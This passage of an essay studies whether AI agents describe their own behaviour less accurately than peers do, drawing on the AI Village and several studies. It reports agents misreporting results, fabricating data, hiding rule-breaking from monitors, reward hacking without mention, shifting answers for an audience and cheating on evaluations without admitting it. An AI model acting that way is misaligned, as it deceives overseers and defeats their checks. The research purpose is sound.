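Another problem is that agents who share a space may take on each other's habits. This happened in Act I, an earlier chat community where people and agents took part as equals, according to its organiser's 2024 funding request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals spread to other agents, and Gemini picked up behaviour from models that had not been trained as assistants. Agents running on the same model, especially Claude Opus, came to speak of themselves as a single collective, although nobody had told them they shared a model. The request gives anecdotes but no measurements.

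If such effects are real, an agent's tendency depends partly on which agents it works with. Suppose the support agent gives way in 40% of cases when it works alone, but in 60% after a month in a shared chat with an agent that always concedes. Its self-report of 40% would then be out of date, while the other agent's report of 60% would be right only for the period they worked together, and partly because of that agent's own influence. A fair comparison has to measure the behaviour in the same social setting that the question is about.

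On Moltbook, by contrast, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* found that agents that interacted directly did not become more alike. But Moltbook agents rarely converse. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of agents whose posts drew comments never joined the discussion under those posts. Agents in Act I and the Village do answer each other, in a shared chat where each agent reads what others have written.

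### The missing count

Nobody has counted how many of the peer descriptions and self-descriptions in these groups were right and how many were wrong. Without both counts, a memorable success such as Opus's message to Grok is weak evidence about peers in general. Grok reportedly fell into the same loop dozens of times that week, and the published account describes one occasion when a peer stopped it. If peers let most of the other loops continue, they were not much better at noticing them than Grok was.

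The Village dataset is large enough for such a count, with about 123,000 chat messages, 165,000 memory entries and 1.14 million steps of computer use, including screenshots. Researchers could collect every message in which an agent says what it or another agent tends to do, then have people check each one against the described agent's actions over the following weeks. They could also search the computer sessions for loops and record whether the agent stopped by itself, stopped after a peer's message, or carried on.

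Researchers would have to use the screenshots, because AI Digest warns that agents misreport what happened. Tekofsky says that Claude Opus 4 inflated its results twofold or more, and Binksmith hopes researchers will find out which agents exaggerate their success the most. They would also need AI Digest's log of changes to the agents' instructions, tools and memory, since an agent that seems to have overcome a habit may only have received a new prompt.

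## Context limits, memory and filtered output

An outsider might describe an agent better than the agent does simply because the outsider has seen more of its behaviour. The gap between self-reports and peer reports would then have little to do with self-knowledge, and an engineer could close it by giving the agent records of that behaviour.

### What reaches an agent when someone asks about it

When the engineer asks the support agent how often it drops correct answers, the agent can draw on its weights, its instructions, the current conversation and any notes saved from earlier. Its developer fixed the weights before it served any of these customers, and the current conversation may contain only the engineer's question. The agent can't see its conversations with customers, even one that ended a minute ago, unless somebody supplies them.

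The weights and the instructions together produce the behaviour, so in a sense the weights contain the answer, but the agent may be unable to access it. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* describes an experiment in which Anthropic found that Claude uses one mechanism to know that bananas are yellow and a separate one to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. Similarly, a tendency to give way could shape the support agent's replies to customers without affecting its answer to the engineer.

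Research hasn't settled whether models can read their own internal states. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated experiments like Lindsey's on a wide range of models and concluded that other factors could explain much of the apparent introspection.

A reviewing agent with a month of transcripts has an easier job because it can count how often a behaviour occurs, though it may not be able to read all the transcripts at once. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from 2026, can take in 1 million tokens (words or pieces of words), according to the software developer Simon Willison. If the support agent had 3,000 conversations of 2,000 tokens each, such a reviewer could read about 500 at a time. A random 500 would be plenty, since with a true rate of 40%, chance would typically put the estimate off by only about 2 percentage points. The latest 500 might be a worse guide, for instance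 if a faulty product had brought in unusually angry customers that week.

The agent can also have the fuller record. Suppose it can search a log of all 3,000 conversations, while the peer sees only the 100 that ended in a complaint. Customers who get what they want rarely complain, so the agent may have given way in just 5 of those 100. The peer would report a rate of 5%, while the agent could find the true rate of 40% by counting the cases in the full log.

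An experimenter could test how much the records matter by swapping them between the agent and the outside observer. If the records explain the gap in accuracy, whoever has the better log should predict better, and the gap should close when both read the same log. Blandfort and Pawar ran part of this test. Their outside analyst forecast better than the models even when both had the same history, probably because it was the more skilled forecaster, so an outsider can have advantages other than a better record.

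However, their models received measured rates. With raw transcripts, the agent and the peer would each have to identify the concessions before counting them, and they might not count the same ones.

### Errors that enter through the notes

An agent that keeps notes can use them as well as its weights, but the notes can be wrong. Tekofsky told Thing of Things that a Village agent in effect has amnesia at every step and tries to work out what has happened by reading its notes and the history.

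In a side experiment, Tekofsky asked models with empty memories to open a Twitter account. The Claude models refused on ethical grounds or ran into a bot-detection test. OpenAI's o3 replied that it couldn't do it, but made up a username, a password and an account, and reported those. Looking back through the data, she found that o3 was quicker than the other models to fill a gap with placeholder data, and that it then forgot it had made the data up, produced reasons why the data existed, and treated it as real.

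Tekofsky thinks o3 had fooled itself, although its behaviour looks like lying to an observer. If someone had asked o3 afterwards whether it invents data, nothing in its notes would have indicated that it does. A peer that had watched it fill in the username could have answered correctly.

Peers sometimes make such errors too. When AI Digest set the Village the goal of reducing global poverty, the agents built a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits and emailed charities about it. One charity replied politely that it had reviewed the tool and did not want it. The agent that received the reply, which Tekofsky thinks was a Claude Opus model, told the group chat that the charity had reviewed the tool and thanked them. Other agents then told more charities that an organisation had reviewed their tool. About ten emails later they were claiming that the organisation was using it, and after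 ten more that it was "globally deployed".

Even a small error rate adds up when agents keep rewriting one another's summaries. If each rewriting has a 5% chance of distorting a claim, the chance that the claim survives 20 rewritings intact is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. But forgetting alone doesn't explain why the errors all made the tool sound more successful than it was, since random errors would sometimes have made it sound less successful.

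A long shared log of chat messages would not have helped a peer here, because the messages already contained the mistake. The peer would have needed the charity's email. To test whether poor notes cause poor self-reports, researchers could give one copy of an agent its notes and another copy the original emails, files and screenshots, then ask both how the agent tends to behave. If poor notes are the cause, the second copy should be more accurate, and a peer that reads only the notes should repeat the first copy's mistakes. The AI Village dataset contains both the notes and the screenshots.

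An agent may still misjudge its own behaviour even when it has the original records. One of the Claude models in the Village praised its moves throughout a game of mahjong and described the resulting board, although it never matched a tile and nothing on the screen changed. It misread the screen, so a better memory would not have prevented the error.

Notes can also change the behaviour that the agent is supposed to describe. Tekofsky has noticed that agents with a long history in the Village sometimes don't object to things that fresh copies refuse to do. She isn't sure why, and the two groups' circumstances differed. For example, the Claude models that refused to open Twitter accounts would have had to do it themselves, while staff helped the Village's regular agents set theirs up. If the difference is real, an engineer who questions a fresh copy of the support agent may not learn how the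 copy that has served customers all month behaves. Kocielnik and colleagues similarly found that self-reports about sycophancy stopped matching behaviour when the two came from separate conversations.

### Self-descriptions learned from text about older systems

An agent without any record of its behaviour still answers questions about itself, so it must be drawing on its training. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) ran quick experiments on what recent models have learned about themselves this way. With no instructions that could reveal the answer, the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI were asked which model they were, and could give several guesses with a probability for each. They identified their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their tier within it, such as Haiku or Opus, or their version, such as Opus 5 or Opus 5.5. In an ordinary chat product, the instructions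 supply these facts.

The models also estimated their own scores on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Recent models underestimated their scores. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, gave a similar estimate to Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the company's small, fast models.

Variengien then gave the models access to the web and let them write code to test their own abilities, but their estimates barely changed. Most of the changes came when a model worked out its training cutoff and inferred that it must have been released later. Anyone else who knew the cutoff could have made the same inference.

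This last result is a problem for the idea that agents lack only a record. The models could have made one by testing themselves, but that would hardly have changed what they said. However, a model can't place itself on the index without knowing how other models score, so it may not have learned much from solving a hard problem. A fairer test would be to ask a model which of 50 specific tasks it could complete, before and after it tried similar ones.

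Variengien suggests that models' ideas of themselves come less from their own behaviour than from outside evidence, such as text about earlier AI systems. Most of a model's training text was written before the model existed, so that text can describe its predecessors at length but not the model itself. Developers then train the model on millions of difficult tasks, but it seems to retain no memory of how well it did.

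If this explanation is right, a new model's self-report should fit older models better than it fits the new one. It should include weaknesses that developers have since fixed and leave out new habits. Models that learned from similar text should also describe themselves in similar ways even when they differ, as Fable and Haiku did.

*Know Thyself?* (2025) provides some indirect support. Models in that study generally knew which family they belonged to, which should have helped them recognise their own writing. But when asked which model had produced a text, they mostly named GPT and Claude models, and their reasoning often associated those families with advanced systems and high-quality text. This would be expected if the models had picked up the families' reputations from their training data, though the task did not involve describing behaviour.

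Some of the text that misleads agents may be about people. When AI Digest asked the Village to run an experiment on human subjects, the agents designed one with 120 conditions. They assumed they had researchers, an ethics board and money to pay participants, as a university might. *The Artificial Self* argues more generally that learning mostly from human data does not by itself teach an AI system to understand its own circumstances.

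Blandfort and Pawar's results partly fit the explanation, since a model's description of itself was about as accurate for other models as for the model itself. But their models also forecast less harmful behaviour when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. Text about older systems should push both answers the same way, so the difference needs another cause. A strict version of the explanation also does not easily account for Betley and colleagues' models, which described habits they had acquired in fine-tuning.

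If knowledge of an agent's tendencies comes from text, a peer may have been trained on more of that text than the agent was. A model released in 2026 could have learned from reviews and transcripts of a 2025 model that the older model was never trained on. Newer peers should then describe older agents better than the agents describe themselves, even without being shown any transcripts. This advantage can't have helped Blandfort and Pawar's analyst with the frontier models in their study, because the analyst was older than those models.

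Variengien's experiments are consistent with the explanation but do not test it directly, because they did not vary what the models had read. An experimenter could test it by training copies of one model on different documents about that model. Some copies would read that the model often gives way to customers, and others that it hardly ever does. If the copies' self-reports matched the documents they had read while their behaviour stayed the same, that would be strong evidence for the explanation.

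However, the behaviour might change. Claude Haiku stood out in the Village for urging itself to go faster and worrying about time limits, and Tekofsky suspects that it somehow knows it is the fast model. Variengien found that models don't know their tier without being told, so Haiku may have got the idea from its name in the instructions. Giving an Opus model the name Haiku would test whether the name alone makes it hurry.

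### Three kinds of filtering

Even an otherwise complete log omits anything that has been filtered out. Software can hide an agent's reasoning and block or change messages, and training can stop a model from mentioning something in the first place. The table splits hidden reasoning into two cases and shows who can no longer see the behaviour in each case.

| What happens | What the agent can see later | What a peer can see |
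|---|---|---|
| Software hides the reasoning from peers | Everything, while the reasoning stays in its context | Messages and actions |
| Software drops the reasoning from later context | Messages and actions | Messages and actions, unless it has a saved copy of the reasoning |
| Software blocks or replaces a message | Whichever version enters its context | Usually the version that got through |
| Training suppresses mention of a behaviour | Actions, without any comment on them | Actions, without any comment on them |

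*Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent running on Google's Gemini 3 that got an unexpected response from one of its tools. In its reasoning, the agent recognised a rule in its instructions and a way to comply, but it broke the rule and planned how to conceal this. Its visible reply concealed the violation, so a peer that read only the reply would have missed it. The agent still had its reasoning at that point, but if the software later dropped that reasoning, the agent would know no more than the peer.

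If peers are at a disadvantage because they can't see an agent's reasoning, they should predict its behaviour better once they can read that reasoning. Likewise, an agent should describe itself better when the software keeps its reasoning in context. Mayne and colleagues' study of self-explanations partly tests the first idea. Some models in the study had no private reasoning to draw on but still explained their own behaviour better than outsiders did, so hidden reasoning can't account for all of that advantage.

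Access to a model's reasoning does not guarantee access to everything that influenced its behaviour. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's newer model of that name can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, although this makes it worse at hard tasks.

When software replaces a model's messages, the model and its peers can be unsure which model they are describing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts, or the service sent them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. A peer that took those answers for Fable's would have been describing Opus. Fable might make the same mistake about itself if Opus's answers later appeared in its conversation history.

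Suppose the support agent's main model gives way in 10% of cases and its fallback model in 40%, and the software sends a fifth of conversations to the fallback. Customers then see a rate of 16% (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40). If the agent reports 10% and a peer reports 16%, both are right, the agent about its main model and the peer about the whole service. If routing is why they disagree, they should agree when both forecast only the main model's replies. Willison notes that Anthropic's interface for developers signals when a safeguard has triggered, so an engineer could mark those cases in the log. The testers were measuring ability, though, so their experience doesn't show how much routing distorts reports about habits.

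### When training removes the mention

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the clearest example of the third kind of filtering. During a small training run that was not part of any production model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means taking a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work. Cheng quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

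If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs of them did, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it discussed openly would have fallen from about 89 to 80. On that assumption, the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, and much of the 61% fall came from using fewer of the telltale terms when it mentioned them.

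Google attributes the change to the penalty because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning. Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors so that the reasoning stays useful for spotting misbehaviour.

This kind of filtering affects the agent and its peers alike, because the missing words were never written. A peer that read only the reasoning could have found at most 88.8% of the shortcuts at the start of the run and 63.6% at the end, and the agent would face the same limit if it later reread its own reasoning. A peer that checked the solutions would not face this limit, since the shortcuts were still in the code. So the engineer should give a reviewer the agent's work as well as its account of it.

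Google measured what the model wrote while solving tasks, which may differ from what it would say if asked how often it takes shortcuts. An experimenter could ask this of copies of the model saved at the start and end of the run. If the later copy reported fewer shortcuts despite taking more, the penalty would have damaged its self-report as well as its reasoning. If it reported the increase, the penalty would have changed only what the model wrote while it worked.

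## Self-presentation

Even an agent with a complete log might describe itself as better than it is, as people do in job interviews. The support agent's "never" may be an example of this.

Training may have given the model a habit of describing the ideal assistant. When the engineer asks how often it drops correct answers, it describes how an assistant ought to behave, and it may have no idea of the real rate. Alternatively, the agent may adjust to its audience and reassure the engineer more than it would reassure someone else. Or it may be concealing the real rate by deliberately giving a different answer. Only this last explanation requires the agent to know the real rate.

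| What changes | Habit of describing the ideal assistant | Adjustment to an audience | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audience | The answer stays the same | The answer moves towards what the new audience wants | The agent admits more to an audience it considers harmless |
| The subject, from "you" to other agents | The denial weakens for AI in general but may cover any named assistant | The effect depends on whom the audience cares about | The agent has less to hide, so the denial weakens |
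| The stakes | Little changes unless the question makes the behaviour sound worse | The answer becomes more agreeable when the audience can reward or punish the agent | The agent denies more when an admission would cost it something |

An answer that becomes more favourable as the stakes rise fits both adjustment and concealment. If the agent is concealing what it knows, it should also give accurate information specific to itself when a question removes its reason to hide that information.

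### A policy in place of a frequency

Blandfort and Pawar's experiments with wording fit the trained-habit explanation well. When they asked six models about "you", 72% of the individual answers were exactly zero. Changing only the subject of the final question to a typical AI assistant cut this to 49%. Even when shown the exact test questions, models often answered about themselves with a policy, such as "I would not", and about a typical assistant with an estimate.

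The models also erred by similar amounts. A model's self-reports of how often it gave way under pushback were 9 percentage points too low on average, and the other models' self-reports were 8 points too low when compared with that same model's behaviour. For the forbidden tool, both were 32 points too low. We would expect this pattern if the models shared a picture of the ideal assistant. The pattern is harder to explain if each model is hiding its own record, since the records differ, though models with similar training could also have learned to hide the same things.

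Claude Sonnet 5 refused to answer one question about the forbidden tool with reasoning off but answered it with reasoning on. Some refusals may be initial responses that a little reasoning overrides.

### Desirable answers in personality questionnaires

Researchers first noticed the favourable shift in personality questionnaires. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, with a new conversation for each batch. When GPT-4 saw 20 questions at once instead of one, its agreeableness score rose from 3.64 to 4.41 on a five-point scale, and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average shift across the five traits was 1.20 human standard deviations. All the models tested shifted in the desirable direction, and the larger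 and newer ones tended to shift more.

Salecha and colleagues think the models recognised that they were being assessed. Given five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time. When GPT-4 saw only one question but was told it was taking a personality survey, its scores shifted about as much as when it saw five questions together. A habit of agreeing with statements can't explain the whole shift, because about half of it remained after the researchers reversed the meaning of every item.

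GPT-4 appears to have adjusted its answers to an audience, the unseen assessor. But nobody measured its behaviour, so its answers to single questions may have been no more accurate than its answers to sets of twenty.

Later work has changed the method instead of repeating it exactly. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had nine newer models play 50 invented people, first answering honestly and then trying to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the second instruction moved scores in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait. When the models instead had to choose between pairs of equally desirable statements, only four of the 45 shifts remained statistically significant. Their answers still reflected the assigned personalities, though usually less closely than on the rating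 scales.

Because these models were told to look good, the result shows that they know which answers are desirable, but it doesn't measure how far they would shift their answers without that instruction.

A June 2026 study seems at first to contradict Salecha. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 models and separated two things that a questionnaire score usually mixes:

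trait = 3 + (F − R) / 2

response bias = (F + R) / 2 − 3

F is the average rating, from 1 to 5, of statements that describe the trait, and R is the average rating of statements that describe its opposite. The support agent that gave a 4 both to "I hold to my answers when someone disagrees" and to "I change my answer when a customer objects" has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a response bias of +1. An agent that answered so as to look firm would give a 5 and a 1, which produces a trait score of 5 and a response bias of 0.

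Response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the differences between people. Some models tended to give high ratings and others low ones, regardless of what the statements were. Meyer and colleagues doubt that a wish to look good explains this bias, because such a wish would show up in the trait scores instead, as it does in the example.

But their analysis concerns differences between models, and a favourable shift shared by all models would not increase those differences. Their main test also presented each statement in a new conversation, the condition in which Salecha and colleagues found the least bias. GPT-4's scores in that condition were between 2.87 and 3.64, also close to the midpoint. So the two findings are compatible. An engineer who compares two agents' questionnaire scores may be comparing how the agents use the scale,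 and both agents may still describe themselves too favourably when they recognise a test.

### Public and off-the-record answers

*AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) found that agents' language changed when a prompt told them they were being monitored. A reworded version of the unmonitored prompt produced language in between, so the wording has an effect as well as the monitoring. A change of style is weak evidence of whether agents also change what they claim.

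Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues tested this more directly in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (July 2026). In each five-round discussion, two agents running on the same model discussed whether to promote an employee, endorse a climate bill or submit a scientific manuscript. One agent's role gave it reasons for caution, and the other's gave it reasons to go ahead.

In each round, every agent gave a public statement, which its partner could read, and an off-the-record one, described in the prompt as confidential. It also filled in a short survey under both the public and off-the-record conditions. Only the public statements entered the shared history. The agents were never told in the prompts to agree with, persuade or please anybody.

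The researchers then varied the relationship between the agents. In some runs, they added a past favour or a future dependence that gave the cautious agent a reason not to disagree in public. In others, they added background that supported its caution. They tested ten models in 750 runs.

Without background, the cautious agent's public and off-the-record decisions differed 2.8% of the time. With background that supported its caution, they differed 0.5% of the time. When disagreement had negative consequences, they differed 39.9% of the time, while the partner's answers differed only 0.6% of the time. So the kind of social pressure mattered, and a longer prompt alone did not cause the difference.

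The models differ widely, which the average does not reflect. The table shows how often the cautious agent agreed with its partner when it expected to depend on the partner in future.

| Model | Agreed in public | Agreed off the record | Its two answers differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.3% | 6.7% | 90.7% |
| Grok 4 | 77.3% | 6.7% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.0% | 26.7% | 9.3% |
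| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.7% | 26.7% | 21.3% |

Without the pressure, all six models agreed with their partners at most 12% of the time, both on and off the record. When Flash-Lite expected to depend on its partner, its on-the-record and off-the-record answers never differed, but both had moved towards the partner's view. When the pressure came from the past instead, the two answers differed 30.7% of the time. DeepSeek agreed with its partner more often off the record than on the record. A small gap between the two answers therefore doesn't show that an agent resisted the pressure, and promising confidentiality doesn't remove its effect.

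### Why an off-the-record answer is still a self-report

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues explicitly reject reading the off-the-record answer as what the agent really thinks. The model produces both answers in response to a prompt, and whoever asks for the off-the-record answer also reads it. An agent that was concealing something would have no particular reason to trust the promise of confidentiality.

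The model may also be copying a pattern from stories about office politics, in which a person who gives way to a powerful colleague often complains about it in private. A prompt that sets up the same situation could lead the model to write the same scene.

The reasons agents gave off the record are also weak evidence of self-knowledge. In one promotion case, the agent explained that it had sided with the committee in public to honour its sponsor's influence, although it still thought the evidence for promotion was insufficient. The agent knew about the sponsor from its prompt and could read its own earlier public statements, so an outsider with the same text could have offered the same explanation.

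Agents are also not always franker in confidence than in public. In a discussion of the manuscript, an agent running on GPT-OSS-120B admitted in its public survey that it might take a different position if there were no professional consequences. Off the record, it described the same position as independent of those consequences.

The study also has no behaviour to check either answer against, since there is no correct decision about an invented employee. It shows that many agents adjust to an audience, but not which audience gets the more accurate account. To find out, an experimenter could ask the support agent how often it drops correct answers, once in public and once off the record. If it said 5% in public and 35% off the record, and the true rate was 40%, the off-the-record answer would be much more accurate. It would count as self-knowledge only if it were also more accurate than the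 agent's generic report.

### Admitting to broken rules

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, could compare models' self-reports with their behaviour. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system. The rules limit what the model may attack and how. AISI counted any step outside those limits as cheating, such as searching the internet or probing the test software for the solution.

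AISI tested five models, with 475 runs each, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*. All five cheated in some runs. When AISI asked them afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, they did not reliably mention the cheating, and they both named it and called it wrong less than half the time.

An agent can fail this test by leaving out what it did, which makes its account inaccurate, or by describing the action correctly but saying the rules allowed it, which is a disagreement about the rules. The support agent might likewise admit that it changed an answer and add that its job is to give customers what they ask for. In AISI's results, both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview called their conduct acceptable in one published example and unacceptable in another, which doesn't fit well with a fixed habit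 of denial.

AISI says that by "cheating" it does not necessarily mean that the models intended to deceive, and that they may have misunderstood what the rules allowed. Help Net Security puts this more strongly, reporting that AISI doesn't think the models are trying to deceive anyone. The models could also have called their actions acceptable because they were lenient towards their own work, a tendency Khullar and colleagues found in code ratings.

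Some models considered in their written reasoning whether a step would be cheating, and then took it. These runs would be the best place to look for concealment. If a model wrote that an action broke the rules, and could still see that reasoning when it later said the rules allowed the action, misunderstanding would be a poor explanation.

The results offer some evidence that an outside reviewer identifies cheating better than the agent itself does. AISI found the cheating by having another language model read the full record of each run. It adjusted this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much cheating the monitor missed by using examples that people had identified. But AISI also judged the self-reports against the monitor's findings, so the comparison could not show that the self-reports were more accurate. An agent that always confesses would also do well on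 AISI's measure, even if it could not tell whether it had cheated, so it would help to know how often models confess to cheating in runs where they kept to the rules.

### What indirect questions recover

A favourable shift shows that an agent's answer is biased, but not that the agent is withholding a more accurate one. The agent may be miscalibrated, like a scale that always reads two kilograms too low.

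The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) describes work in which models avoided claiming less desirable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly, but expressed them in response to indirect prompts. The models could be concealing these values, but the same pattern would appear if direct questions trigger a description of the ideal assistant and other prompts don't. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need to check whether the indirect answers predict that particular model's behaviour.

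Blandfort and Pawar ran such checks and recovered very little. Their list experiment found no signal, and promises of anonymity did not reduce the denials. They also tried randomised response, a survey technique that gives people an answer they can choose without incriminating themselves. In one model, use of this escape answer was related to how often the model gave way under pushback (+0.47), but only after the researchers had used measured behaviour to work out the direction of the relation. The technique did not work on the other models. Pushing models to admit to more non-zero rates made their forecasts less accurate, whereas accuracy should have improved if the admissions had revealed hidden knowledge.

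The favourable shift also did not help predict how a model's behaviour differed from that of other models. The researchers compared that difference in behaviour with the difference between the model's answer about itself and its answer about AI agents in general. If a model knew where it was unusually reliable, the two differences should have been correlated. In four versions of the test, the correlations ranged from −0.03 to +0.05, and none was distinguishable from zero.

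One result on the support agent's problem leaves some room for hidden knowledge. Some models consistently rated themselves as firmest in the subjects where they gave way most. Reliably backwards answers still contain information, and reversing them raised the correlation for one method from +0.23 to +0.35. But overconfidence would produce the same pattern as concealment. An engineer would also have to measure the agent's behaviour first to learn that its answers were backwards.

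*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a successful recovery of concealed information. Researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and the models then also admitted to specific hidden objectives. Researchers could give the same training to models whose rates of giving way have been measured, leaving those rates out of the training. If the models then predicted their own behaviour more accurately, but not that of other models, concealment would be a much stronger explanation than it is now.

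Concealment is easier to establish for a single planned action. In Shi, Zhang and colleagues' *When Agents Lie*, agents playing repeated games first state a private intention, then announce a move to the others, then act. If an agent privately plans to betray its partners, promises to cooperate, and then betrays them, its action confirms the private statement, so it knew what it would do and announced something else. An off-the-record opinion about a promotion can't be checked against an action in this way. However, the games show only that an agent knew one planned action, not that it knew its tendencies.

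On this evidence, I think the trained habit explains most of the flattering answers models give to direct questions about their behaviour, and that models also adjust their answers to please an audience when the prompt makes somebody's approval matter. Concealment remains possible, especially in runs where a model has written that it is breaking a rule, but most of the measured gap between self-reports and behaviour can be explained without it.

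### Whether peers are polite too

A peer's report is less useful if agents also describe one another favourably. Blandfort and Pawar's models denied that they or any other named model would use the forbidden tool. Even their forecasts for AI agents in general were 35 percentage points too low on that behaviour, compared with 42 points too low for themselves. A peer that answers according to how it thinks an ideal assistant behaves will therefore repeat most of the error in self-reports.

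Politeness may not explain this, because the models had no relationship with the models they were describing. On exam accuracy, which is not an embarrassing trait, the same models' forecasts correlated with the named model's results at +0.15 on average when they described another model and +0.16 when they described themselves, so peers without a record had no advantage over self-description.

The promotion case is closer to politeness. The agent was judging a third party, and it gave a more favourable verdict in public than off the record. It attributed the difference to a sponsor's wishes being at stake. A reviewing agent could likewise judge the support agent more favourably if it learned from its prompt that the reader had built the support agent, or that the two agents would keep working together.

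Suppose the true rate is 40% and the support agent reports 10%. A reviewer reports 35% privately but 20% when the support agent's developer will read the answer. The reviewer's advantage in accuracy over the self-report then falls from 25 points to 10. But if the reviewer lowers its estimates for all situations by the same 15 points, it will still rank the situations correctly.

Agents can judge their peers harshly. Most of the judges in Chae and colleagues' experiment lowered their scores for work labelled as another model's, and a reviewer instructed to find faults may report too many. Nobody seems to have measured how much an agent's report on another's habits changes with its audience. The two-channel method would suit this question well. Each agent would describe itself and its partner, both in public and off the record, and the experimenter would compare all four descriptions with counted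 behaviour. Until that is done, an engineer can avoid telling the reviewer who built the agent and who will read the answer. The engineer can also ask for a count of concessions with the relevant passages attached, which is harder to soften than a general verdict.
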